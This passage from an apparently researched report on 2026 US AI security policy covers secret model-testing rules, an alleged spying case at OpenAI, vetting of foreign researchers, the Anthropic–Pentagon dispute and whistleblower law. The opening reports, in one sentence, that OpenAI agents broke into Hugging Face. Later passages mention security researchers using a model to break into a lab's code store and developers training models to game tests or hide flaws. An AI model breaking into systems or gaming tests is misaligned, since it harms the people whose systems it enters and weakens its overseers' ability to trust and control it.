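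Clayton didn't say what the country should be first to do, so it's unclear how bad second place would be. His appeal to unidentified risks can't be checked, for the same reason that the commission's warning about Chinese surprises couldn't. He also compares being first only with not being first, which leaves out the dangers a leading country can create itself. The United States was already ahead in the summer of 2026, when agents from OpenAI, an American laboratory, broke into Hugging Face. Clayton could reply that the leader meets such problems early, before an enemy can exploit them. That is an advantage only if the leader then takes the time to study what went wrong, and Trump has resisted tighter rules on the grounds that a slowdown would help Chinese companies.

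In a memorandum of 13 October, Attorney General Todd Blanche created a Justice Department group to support the Force. This group can affect individuals more directly than the Force can. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* says that it will coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI, and that its members include the FBI and the department's National Security Division. When the group asks, prosecutors should notify it as an investigation opens and again before they file charges. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* quotes the memorandum's aim that American leadership in AI "be safeguarded against compromise". The memorandum covers fraud and other unlawful conduct as well as spying.

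### Testing under rules nobody has published

The federal framework for testing advanced models began with Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026. The White House finalised the framework in August and has kept it confidential. According to Reddy's *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the order directs national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and related work. Developers may ask whether an unreleased model is strong enough to come under the framework. The NSA runs the test, according to Heise's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, and if a model qualifies, the agency tells developers and researchers "as appropriate".

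The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) noted in July that the government may review a model for up to 30 days, and that the procedures, standards and definitions were still unpublished. Under one clause, the order creates no mandatory licensing. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* calls this the clause that matters most, but notes that a test that can show when a model has become dangerous is exactly what a compulsory system would need.

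| Question | What was public in October 2026 | What was not |
|---|---|---|
| Which models does it cover? | Models with advanced cyber abilities | The benchmark and the score that counts |
| Who runs the test? | The NSA, which develops the benchmark with the government's cybersecurity agency and the Treasury | The procedures they follow |
| How long can a review last? | Up to 30 days | How officials reach a decision |
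| Must a company take part? | The order says no | What happens to one that declines |
| Who may read the framework? | No official answer | Who has it now |

In October Conner was still asking who had access to the framework and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Several senators had written to the administration asking for basic information. Participating companies presumably know the procedures that apply to them, but it is unclear which of their employees may read the document. Outside academics have no obvious way to get it.

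How voluntary the framework is depends on what companies expect to happen if they refuse. In June, Axios' *AI+ Government* described a "shadow AI policy" in which officials steered companies case by case without stating the rules. Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, sets out the order of events. Ten days after the June order, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's models. On 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that officials had approved a broad launch.

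The think-tank, a critic of the administration, infers from the timing that OpenAI acted out of fear. OpenAI may also have thought the request sensible, but a request that arrives two weeks after the government has shut down a competitor's models is not easy to refuse. The think-tank accepts that the action against one of Anthropic's models may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. It objects that no published standard or independent court review would stop an official from favouring one company over another. Its examples of such favouritism are hypothetical.

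The secrecy makes it harder for the people who build models to plan or object. A company in the framework can ask the NSA whether a model in development is likely to qualify, but an engineer may work for months without knowing which ability would trigger a review. Seeing the classified benchmark would require a security clearance, which foreigners can't normally get, so some of the people who know a model best could not judge the test's quality. An employee who thought reviewers had missed a danger would have no published standard to cite in a complaint. Outside researchers can't repeat the test or find its mistakes.

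There are good reasons to keep part of this secret. A published test would help attackers and let developers train a model to do well or badly on it. The June order, as printed in the Federal Register, also sets up a clearinghouse through which the government, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure find and repair software flaws, and nobody should announce a flaw before it is repaired. These reasons justify withholding test questions and unrepaired flaws, but not the definition of a covered model or the way to appeal.

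### The testing centre

Until 2026 the Commerce Department's AI testing centre published some research that outsiders could examine. The centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Its director started in April and lost the job within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the centre has had no permanent leader since. In August, Congress began asking why it had stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed.

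Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect people who still work there. Some observers think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention. Critics fear that officials could soften its findings to please the industry, though none of those quoted gave an example.

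The loss of published research matters even if every finding is honest, because testing methods go out of date. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist about to join the University of California, Berkeley, gave the example of an AI agent that books a flight. Older tests checked only whether the final booking was right, so they could miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way. A specialist such as Kapoor could point out any similar fault in the centre's tests only after reading how they worked.

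Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, links the secrecy to the appointments of Clayton and Michael. He thinks they frame model safety as a national security matter that needs official discretion, and push aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. This is close to what political scientists mean by securitisation. Testing for dangerous cyber abilities is partly a national security matter, but it's harder to see why a report on whether an AI agent books flights safely would be.

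### The recording device at OpenAI

On 13 October 2026, the date of Blanche's memorandum, the Justice Department announced the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer at OpenAI. Prosecutors allege that he wrapped a recorder in toilet paper and hid it behind a television in an executive conference room. Compton and Casiano (2026), in *Saudi national accused of planting recording device in OpenAI executive conference room*, report that executives used the room for confidential talks about research, products and business plans. Prosecutors charged him with intercepting spoken communications, which carries a maximum sentence of five years in prison.

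Dnews' *Υπάλληλος της ΑΙ κατηγορείται ότι «φύτεψε» συσκευή καταγραφής*, a Greek article based on a BBC report, gives the first version of events. Staff found the device on 30 September, two days after Alfozan allegedly installed it. Prosecutors say he went back to check on it on 5 October, and the same day security staff found a similar recorder in a bag he had left elsewhere in the building. OpenAI said it used its own AI models to trace the device to him. It has dismissed him and says there is no sign that anyone took source code, model weights or customer data.

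Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that prosecutors later alleged that his personal laptop held more than 160 hours of recordings, including at least one meeting between OpenAI and a foreign government, and that he had recorded dozens of meetings over three weeks in September. If so, he must have had a recorder in place well before 28 September. They also allege that he used an internal AI tool to look for details of OpenAI's dealings with Saudi officials and with Humain, an AI company backed by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund.

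Alfozan has pleaded not guilty. His lawyers say the government has shown no evidence that he worked for Saudi intelligence, and describe him as an over-curious tinkerer. One of them told Combs (2026), in *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’*, that Alfozan had come to America with a dream. His contacts prove little by themselves. He was OpenAI's only Saudi employee and well known in circles linking Silicon Valley and Saudi Arabia, so it isn't very surprising that he knew the Saudi communications minister. If the recordings are what prosecutors say they are, which no court has yet decided, they would be much harder to explain as curiosity.

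Even if every allegation is true, the case gives limited support to vetting people when they are hired. Alfozan joined OpenAI in July 2025, and prosecutors say his contacts with Saudi officials took place in August and September 2026. A routine check of the room found the recorder. Tighter limits on the internal AI tool would have made it harder to find out which executives were meeting whom. In the earlier case of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer convicted by a jury in January, the Justice Department said he had secretly worked for two Chinese companies while still at Google. Reviewing employees' business ties after they are hired might catch this kind of conduct.

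### What former staff had warned about

Several former employees of OpenAI said the discovery did not surprise them. Five people familiar with the company's practices told Reuters, in a report carried by The Indian Express, that staff had raised security concerns with executives and the board since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Some came away thinking that managers cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic.

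The complaints about OpenAI's security were fairly specific. The company kept most of its code in one shared store, so anyone with access could read details of projects unrelated to their own job. Much of the research documentation was on Slack, a messaging service, and GitHub, a code-sharing service. Staff often altered the sandboxes, the isolated systems in which they tested new models, and the altered versions were not always checked for weaknesses. In 2023 a hacker got into company-wide Slack channels and took details about GPT-4. Aschenbrenner, who was then at the company, gave some board members a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab".

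OpenAI disputes part of this account. It says that the shared store contains neither the model weights nor all of its code, that much of its most sensitive work is in separate stores with strict limits, and that it now reviews its internal tools regularly. One of the five sources confirmed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work. In August 2026, according to one source, a senior executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security. All five sources are anonymous, and people who have left a company may remember their warnings as clearer than they were. But researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI gave the complaints some support in July, when they used an Anthropic model to get into employees' accounts and reach the shared store. The size of the code once offered some protection because a thief could get lost in it, but AI agents can now search it.

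In late October the start-up Cathedral Systems said it had accessed Slack channels where Anthropic's staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic described the data as business contacts and basic account records.

OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to hire people who used to do security work for the state. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA and closes off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Anthropic has hired from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching its own staff. Meta's AI laboratory has a building that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

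In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain takes this step only after China has stolen a model, but the real companies have acted without any known theft of that kind. Anthropic told investors that people had already applied for jobs under false identities, and that states or competitors might put pressure on staff after they joined. Those are sound reasons to look more closely at employees. But a team with access to their messages could also find out who has been talking to a regulator or a journalist. OpenBrain uses its clearance rule against possible whistleblowers. There is no public evidence that either company has done anything similar, though an employee would have little chance of knowing if it had.

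### Vetting foreign researchers

The Anthropic order of 12 June affected staff as well as customers. It required a licence to let any "foreign person" use the two models, even inside the United States. In export law, that term broadly means anyone who is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it closed the models to everyone and barred its own foreign employees, some of whom had presumably helped to build the models, from using them. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. The Brennan Center (2026) called the episode chaotic, and nobody had assessed the individuals it affected.

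Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* proposes a way to avoid another such ban. It cites a report by The Information that officials had earlier considered barring foreign staff from the most advanced models altogether, but that the industry persuaded them not to. It also cites a presidential memorandum, issued a week before the Anthropic order, which lists "personnel vetting" among the kinds of help that defence, energy and intelligence agencies could offer AI companies.

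The proposal builds on an export rule that has applied to other industries for decades. If a company shows controlled technology to a foreign employee in California, the law treats this as an export to that person's country. Aerospace and chip companies comply by using a technology control plan, which covers physical and computer security, staff screening, training and self-checks. AI companies would also have to record what employees type into a model and what it returns. A log of who opened which file would not be enough, because a model can produce controlled information on request.

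How closely the company examined someone would depend on the harm that person's access could do:

| Access | Vetting |
|---|---|
| Most jobs | A check of immigration status and of official lists of restricted people |
| Unreleased models, or tests of a model's ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks | A review of ties to certain countries, such as regular travel, continuing contacts and business interests |
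| The power to move model weights or switch off a model's safeguards | A detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting, based on the government's guidelines for security clearances |

Graded vetting matches the risk much better than a ban by nationality. As of 2023, about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad, so a general ban would do enormous damage. Simon (2026), in a brief for the Quincy Institute, a think-tank that favours military restraint, calls exclusion by nationality "strategic self-harm" because it sends talent elsewhere and speeds up China's efforts to do without America. Simon also accepts tighter controls in clearly defined sensitive areas, so he and the supporters of graded vetting disagree mostly about how far those areas extend. In an AI company, they could come to include nearly everyone who uses an unreleased model.

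Nationality would also still matter in other ways. Existing exceptions let companies share some controlled technology with citizens of partner countries, but no comparable exception covers Chinese citizens. Each would need a separate licence and would have to stay away from the controlled work while officials considered the application. American policy is to refuse Chinese citizens licences for technical data about weapons, so the proposal would probably keep them out of tests designed to make a model produce such data. A review of ties to China will also raise more questions about a researcher from Shanghai than about an equally loyal one from Toronto. Just Security proposes judging people by their contacts and conduct, but someone whose parents live in China can't do much about those contacts.

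People more worried about spying could argue that the scheme is too weak. It grew out of export law, which concerns foreigners, but an American citizen with the same access could copy the same weights. Former intelligence officials told Harris and Harris that Beijing also pressures American citizens through their relatives. If the harm depends on access, the company should vet everyone who has it, which would also make the system fairer. The tiers would do little about a recorder in a conference room, since what executives say there may not be controlled technology.

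California law also complicates staff vetting. An employer that commissions a report on someone from an outside investigator must tell that person what the inquiry covers and get written permission, and the person can ask for a copy. Tom Lyons, whose organisation works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that a company can't sensibly hand a job candidate its counterintelligence assessment. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and only advise the company whether to grant access. Congress could also override the state's rules for a few defined jobs.

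That would protect an investigator's sources, but a researcher might lose a job over evidence that neither she nor her employer had seen. Under a 1995 executive order, even the government's clearance system normally gives people written reasons for a refusal and a chance to appeal. A company that took the government's advice without these steps would give its staff less protection than the Pentagon gives its own, and could still turn away the wrong person.

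### When security slows the race

Security measures take time, and the people who want more of them often also say there is no time to spare. Will DePue, who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that the leaders of AI companies "can't sacrifice velocity for security", even against the country's greatest adversaries. OpenAI took engineers off other work when it moved them to security in August. Government reviews also take time, sometimes a month. The administration warns against slowing down, but it delayed the general release of GPT-5.6, which launched first to a small group. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and promised to reach general release as fast as possible. The approval came 12 days later.

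No company has published figures on how much security slows it down, and the effect depends on the rival. Security helps the United States stay ahead of China, since a model that Chinese spies can quickly copy gives the country no useful lead. But it mostly hinders OpenAI in competing with Google or Anthropic. If OpenAI spends two months on its defences and its American competitors don't, it falls two months behind them, even though the United States has lost no ground to China. The former employees told Reuters that OpenAI's managers had these competitors in mind.

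A manager can therefore cite the national race as a reason for staff to accept surveillance and commercial competition as a reason to delay the sandboxes. A common security standard would reduce the conflict, because no company would fall behind another by meeting it. The pact that the leading companies signed with Trump in September is voluntary, and the administration hasn't said how it will check compliance. The testing framework might contain a common standard, but the known details concern what models can do to other people's computers, not how well the companies protect their own.

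## Refusing and speaking out: Google in 2018, Anthropic and AI company staff in 2026

Staff have fought military uses of their work more openly than any other demand that states make of AI researchers. Google's employees won such a fight in 2018, but the resulting pledge lasted less than seven years. In 2026 a whole company, Anthropic, refused two military uses of its AI, and the US government tried to stop every military supplier from doing business with it.

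### Project Maven

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 to apply machine learning to drone video. Drones were recording far more than analysts could watch, so the software would pick out vehicles, people and other objects for them. Google joined that September as a subcontractor. Diane Greene, who ran its cloud business, told staff the work was worth $9 million. Internal emails that journalists later obtained gave figures of $15 million at first and perhaps $250 million a year eventually.

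Maven was public knowledge, but Google's part in it was not. Some engineers found out and raised it on internal discussion boards, and in March 2018 the technology site Gizmodo reported it. Google replied that the software only flagged images for people to review. In April the *New York Times* published a letter of protest signed by more than 3,000 employees, a number that later reached about 4,000. They asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project and promise never to build "warfare technology". About a dozen employees resigned.

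On 1 June Greene told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019. A week later Pichai published AI principles that included a pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that broke international norms. The same month, Bloomberg reported that a group of engineers had also refused to build an "air gap", a physical separation of secret data from other data, which Google needed to win more sensitive contracts.

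The protest changed Google much more than the Pentagon. Other contractors, including Palantir, took over the work. In 2024 an American military official told Bloomberg that Maven had helped find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria. Google's staff had therefore been right that image-sorting software could end up guiding weapons, but their refusal did not prevent this.

### Google's return to military work

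In February 2025 Google dropped the pledge. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and a colleague said that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. This is a mild form of the urgency argument. In its new principles, Google promised human oversight and respect for international law but no longer ruled out weapons. By the end of that year Google had a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million, and its Gemini model was the first on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff.

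Protests have had less effect since 2018. In April 2024 Google dismissed about 50 people, by the protesters' count, after sit-ins over a cloud contract with the Israeli government. A year later, the *Financial Times* reported that about 300 DeepMind staff in London were trying to join a union, partly because of the company's military ties. In April 2026 more than 600 Google employees asked Pichai to refuse classified military work. They argued that only refusal could ensure the company avoided harmful uses, which might otherwise happen without their knowledge. The next day, *The Information* reported that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified systems for any lawful government purpose.

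The 2026 letter had fewer than a sixth as many signatures as the 2018 one. The dismissals may have frightened people, or more of them may now accept military work, but the number of signatures doesn't show which. The staff were right about secrecy, though. Engineers could object to Maven in 2018 because they could find out about it, and most of them would not have been able to find out about a classified project.

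### The two uses Anthropic refused

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is separate from the export order that closed two of the company's models in June 2026. It began in autumn 2025, and most of the facts are undisputed, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The Pentagon had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 had signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed much military work, including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

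In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could do, though better models might remove that objection. He objected to mass surveillance mainly because AI makes possible kinds of spying that existing law was not written to address. A lawful use could therefore still be an abuse, and it would take better laws to resolve this objection.

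Anthropic cannot see what the Pentagon types into Claude, so it could not enforce either limit and was relying on the Pentagon to keep its promise.

### The Pentagon's case against limits

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. He argued that Congress makes the law, the president commands the armed forces, and an unelected supplier that adds its own limits takes a share of that power. Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, wrote that operational control belonged to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company", as MeriTalk reported.

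Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, also had a practical objection. He said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had suggested the Pentagon could call them for an exception to one of the limits. No commander would want to depend on such a call during an attack. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) relays a CNBC interview from November 2026 in which Michael said that the Pentagon's supply chain consists largely of weapons developers, so an AI model those developers may not use for weapons is a risk to the supply chain.

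Hegseth and Michael are right that a company could gain a worrying amount of power over an army that depends on it. But that is a reason to buy from another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch. It is also easier to plan around a supplier that states in advance what it will not sell than one that changes its mind. Requiring uses to be lawful is a weaker safeguard than it sounds when they are classified, because very few people can check them.

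The Pentagon seems to have accepted similar limits from OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic. OpenAI says its contracts prohibit using its technology for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The contracts are not fully public, but an extract that OpenAI published in February let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, so the limits may do little more than restate existing law. Amodei thought so and called them "safety theater" in a memo to his staff.

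### The ultimatum

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits. The two threats contradict each other, because they imply that Claude is both a danger to national security and essential to it.

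Amodei answered publicly on 26 February that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then ordered that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He also told Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

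The formal designation came on 3 March. It was based on a four-page memo by Michael, who had been negotiating with Anthropic for three months. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and said they were "very close here". By September Anthropic was still the only American company to have received the designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

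Hegseth did not carry out his other threat, to use the Defense Production Act, so no court has decided whether that law can force a company to supply an AI model on the government's terms.

### Two laws and two courts

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws. Anthropic had to challenge each designation in a different court, and the courts reached opposite results. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains that one law protects military systems and the other covers purchasing across the federal government.

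| | District court, California, 27 August | Appeals court, Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can be a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
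| Is bad intent needed? | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish criticism | A contract dispute |
| Could it act before hearing Anthropic? | No | Yes |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin first considered free speech. She held that the First Amendment protected Anthropic's public arguments about how the government should use AI, even when they concerned a contract, and that the punishment would deter an ordinary person from speaking. The government then had to show that it would have imposed the same punishment if Anthropic had refused in private, and it could not. The same limits had been in force for two years without anyone calling them a risk. Hegseth had complained in a post of Anthropic's "arrogance", and Michael had written in a memo that the risk had grown as the company became more hostile "through the press".

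Lin also held that the law did not fit the facts, because it concerns hidden sabotage and Anthropic had stated its position openly. Michael had warned in his memo that the company could switch Claude off in the middle of an operation, but Anthropic produced evidence that it cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government gave up that claim and argued instead that a future version might contain hidden flaws. Lin replied that the Pentagon tests each version before using it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people can't fully inspect.

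The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted only part of what Anthropic asked for. Judge Lin rejected the company's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

The appeals court in Washington was interpreting a broader law. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the case was decided on the meaning of the word "manipulate". Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks. He had no reason to doubt that the company's intentions were noble, but he wrote that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in the Associated Press's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

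Katsas was thinking about future models. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), he said at the hearing in May that AI would be "totally different" in three months. This is a better argument than Michael's original one, because the Pentagon would keep needing new versions of Claude, Anthropic would train each of them, and tests may miss something a developer has deliberately hidden. But the same is true of every AI supplier, and the government had no evidence that Anthropic planned to hide anything.

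Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside nearby words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and concluded that it meant deliberate deception or subversion. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced a limit officials disliked. Lawyers in the National Law Review add that this reading could even cover a software company able to cut off customers who don't pay. Teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests, which is ordinary safety work for AI researchers, can now count as manipulation under this law.

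The courts also disagreed about the Pentagon's motive, partly because they drew different conclusions from its decision to keep negotiating after Amodei criticised its position. The appeals court took this as a sign that his speech had not caused the designation. Lin thought the Pentagon wanted to punish Anthropic in public and then make a deal quietly. Her explanation fits the email of 4 March better, since an official who feared sabotage by Anthropic was unlikely to be close to signing a contract with it.

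### Was there time for a hearing?

Judges rarely examine premise 8 of the urgency argument, that there is no time to check before acting, but they did in these cases. Hegseth had declared an urgent national security interest, which let him act before Anthropic saw the evidence against it. Lin found no urgency. She wrote that officials could have shown Anthropic the memo first and would then have learned that the main fear in it was mistaken. The government later filed all the evidence on the public docket, so it wasn't secret either.

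The appeals court held that the government had a legitimate need to move quickly and that Anthropic could object afterwards. In April it had already refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the summary of that order in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges did not want to manage how the military obtained AI during the war with Iran.

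The Pentagon's conduct suggests that it could have waited a few weeks. It gave its departments 180 days to remove Claude, and it used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited by Freedom Bunker. In September, more than six months after the order took "immediate" effect, officials were still moving classified work to other suppliers and hoped to finish by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

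The surviving designation bars Claude from the Pentagon and from contractors' work for it, but not from the rest of the government. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes Anthropic's objection that the ruling turned a law aimed at "hostile foreign actors" against ordinary contractors. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government urged the court on 18 November to refuse, arguing that the case raised no legal question of wide importance.

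### What individual employees did

Anthropic's staff could rely on their employer to refuse, but people at its competitors had to decide for themselves. As Hegseth's deadline approached, several hundred employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter. "We Will Not Be Divided" asked their leaders to refuse the same two uses, so that the Pentagon could not play the companies off against one another. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the order against Anthropic. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned a week later. She said that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal weapons without human authorisation had deserved more thought than the company gave them.

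Other employees filed court briefs. A group from OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, supported Anthropic in a Washington case. In California, 38 people from leading AI companies argued that punishing Anthropic would make experts afraid to discuss the technology's risks. Lin cited their brief when she found that the government's actions would deter speech. That brief is a clearer case of employees at a rival company affecting the outcome than the open letter, which did not stop OpenAI's agreement.

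In July, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", the largest appeal of the year. It asked the US government to support international means of slowing automated AI development, without committing anyone to an immediate halt. Signing was less risky than leaking, because the signatories could give an opinion on policy without having to reveal anything confidential.

The First Amendment protected Anthropic from the government, but it does not protect employees from a private employer. California law forbids employers to control workers' political activities, and federal labour law protects staff who act together over working conditions, but it is doubtful whether a protest about how customers use a product counts as either. Employees who sign such a letter are relying partly on their employer's need for their skills for protection.

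### What staff may disclose about confidential work

A researcher who wants to reveal facts, as well as opinions, needs to know whether they are confidential or classified. Breaking a confidentiality contract can lead to dismissal or a lawsuit, and disclosing classified information can lead to prison. American law allows some disclosures of both kinds:

| What the researcher knows | Who may hear it | Main limit |
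|---|---|---|
| A company secret that points to a breach of the law | Government officials or a lawyer, in confidence | The purpose must be to report or investigate the breach |
| A catastrophic danger at an AI company in California | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or managers | Protects only staff whose job is to deal with serious safety risks |
| Lawbreaking, gross waste or a danger to public safety under a Pentagon contract | Inspectors general, members of Congress, contract officials or managers | Does not cover intelligence agencies or permit leaks of classified information |
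| A serious abuse in a classified intelligence programme | An inspector general and, by a set procedure, the intelligence committees of Congress | Does not cover disagreements about policy |

None of these rules protects someone who gives company secrets to a journalist. The whistleblower in *AI 2027* who takes a safety memo to the *New York Times* could lose their job if the memo was confidential and go to prison if it was classified.

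The protection for people who disclose company secrets comes from a 2016 federal law and covers only reports of suspected lawbreaking. This leaves out much of what worries AI researchers, because few laws set safety standards for models. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this point in an open letter. They asked companies to let staff raise concerns publicly as long as they protected trade secrets.

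California filled part of the gap with a law known as SB 53, in force since January 2026. It protects employees who manage safety risks at developers of the most advanced models. They can report a danger if they reasonably believe that it is specific and substantial and that the developer is creating it through a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously within the company and tell them each month what the company has done about the report. But an engineer who works on something else and comes across the same danger has to rely on more general laws.

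The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would extend this kind of protection nationwide. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it with bipartisan support in May 2025, and two House members introduced a matching bill. It would protect current and former staff and contractors who tell their managers, federal officials or Congress about a violation of federal law or a substantial and specific danger from AI. Anyone punished for doing so could seek reinstatement and double back pay, and employment contracts could not be used to waive these rights. The bill was still in committee in early 2026, and there is no sign that Congress has passed it since.

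### The gap for classified work

The bill would not lift the rules on classified information. Giving such information to someone without clearance can bring ten years in prison for each offence, and courts have not let defendants argue that the disclosure served the public.

An Act of 1998 lets people in intelligence programmes, including contractors' staff, take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, an official who investigates an agency from within. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible, and the head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees of Congress. If the inspector general finds it not credible, the person may still go to the committees but must first ask the agency how to do so securely.

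Under the Act, an urgent concern can be a serious abuse, a breach of the law or a false statement to Congress, but not "differences of opinions concerning public policy matters". Suppose an engineer on a classified project sees an AI system choosing targets in a way that is lawful but, in her view, dangerously unreliable. An official could easily call her concern a difference of opinion. California's law would not help her, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal government activity. Amodei made almost the same objection to Claude's use in weapons, and could make it publicly because the contract he was discussing was not classified. The engineer could resign, as Rotblat did in 1944, but she could not tell her colleagues why.

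Retaliation is also harder to fight. The law forbids an agency to revoke someone's clearance as punishment for a lawful report. But since a 1988 Supreme Court ruling, courts have generally refused to judge whether a clearance decision was right, so her appeal would stay within the executive branch. Without a clearance she could not do the job, even if her employer wanted to keep her.

### The case for limits on disclosure

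There are good reasons not to let every worried researcher decide alone what to publish. Someone may learn to make a weapon from a report on how a model helps to make one. The researcher may also be mistaken. In a compartmentalised programme, an engineer may see an alarming test result but not the safeguard that another team has added.

A researcher's sincere conviction isn't enough to justify disclosure either. Ted Hall, who gave the plutonium bomb's design to Moscow, thought he was making the world safer. A rule that let researchers disclose whatever their consciences required would have protected him too.

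Leaks can also damage the side they are meant to help, and make colleagues less frank. Amodei's memo about OpenAI's agreement was meant for his own employees, but The Information published it. The government then used it in court as evidence that Anthropic was hostile, although the memo had become public only after the designation. Managers who have seen this may put less in writing, which would make it harder for a safety team to find out what they think.

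These arguments support controlling who hears a disclosure, and they are much stronger against publication than against a confidential report to someone with the power to investigate. They therefore depend on the people who receive such reports being independent. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's.

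## Whether secrecy and urgency can create a duty

A state can punish a researcher for talking, and an employer can dismiss one for refusing a task, but the researcher may have done nothing wrong in either case. Officials who argue from secrecy or urgency usually want people not only to obey but also to accept that they have a duty to keep silent or to do the work. Philosophers have considered such claims mostly in connection with war, where states demand much more of people.

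### Walzer's supreme emergency

The American political philosopher Michael Walzer gave the best-known account of what an emergency can justify. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he argues that a country fighting a just war may break the rule against deliberately killing civilians only in a "supreme emergency". The danger must be both imminent and "of an unusual and horrifying kind", such as the enslavement or massacre of a people. An ordinary defeat doesn't qualify, even if it is close. The country must also have run out of other ways to fight.

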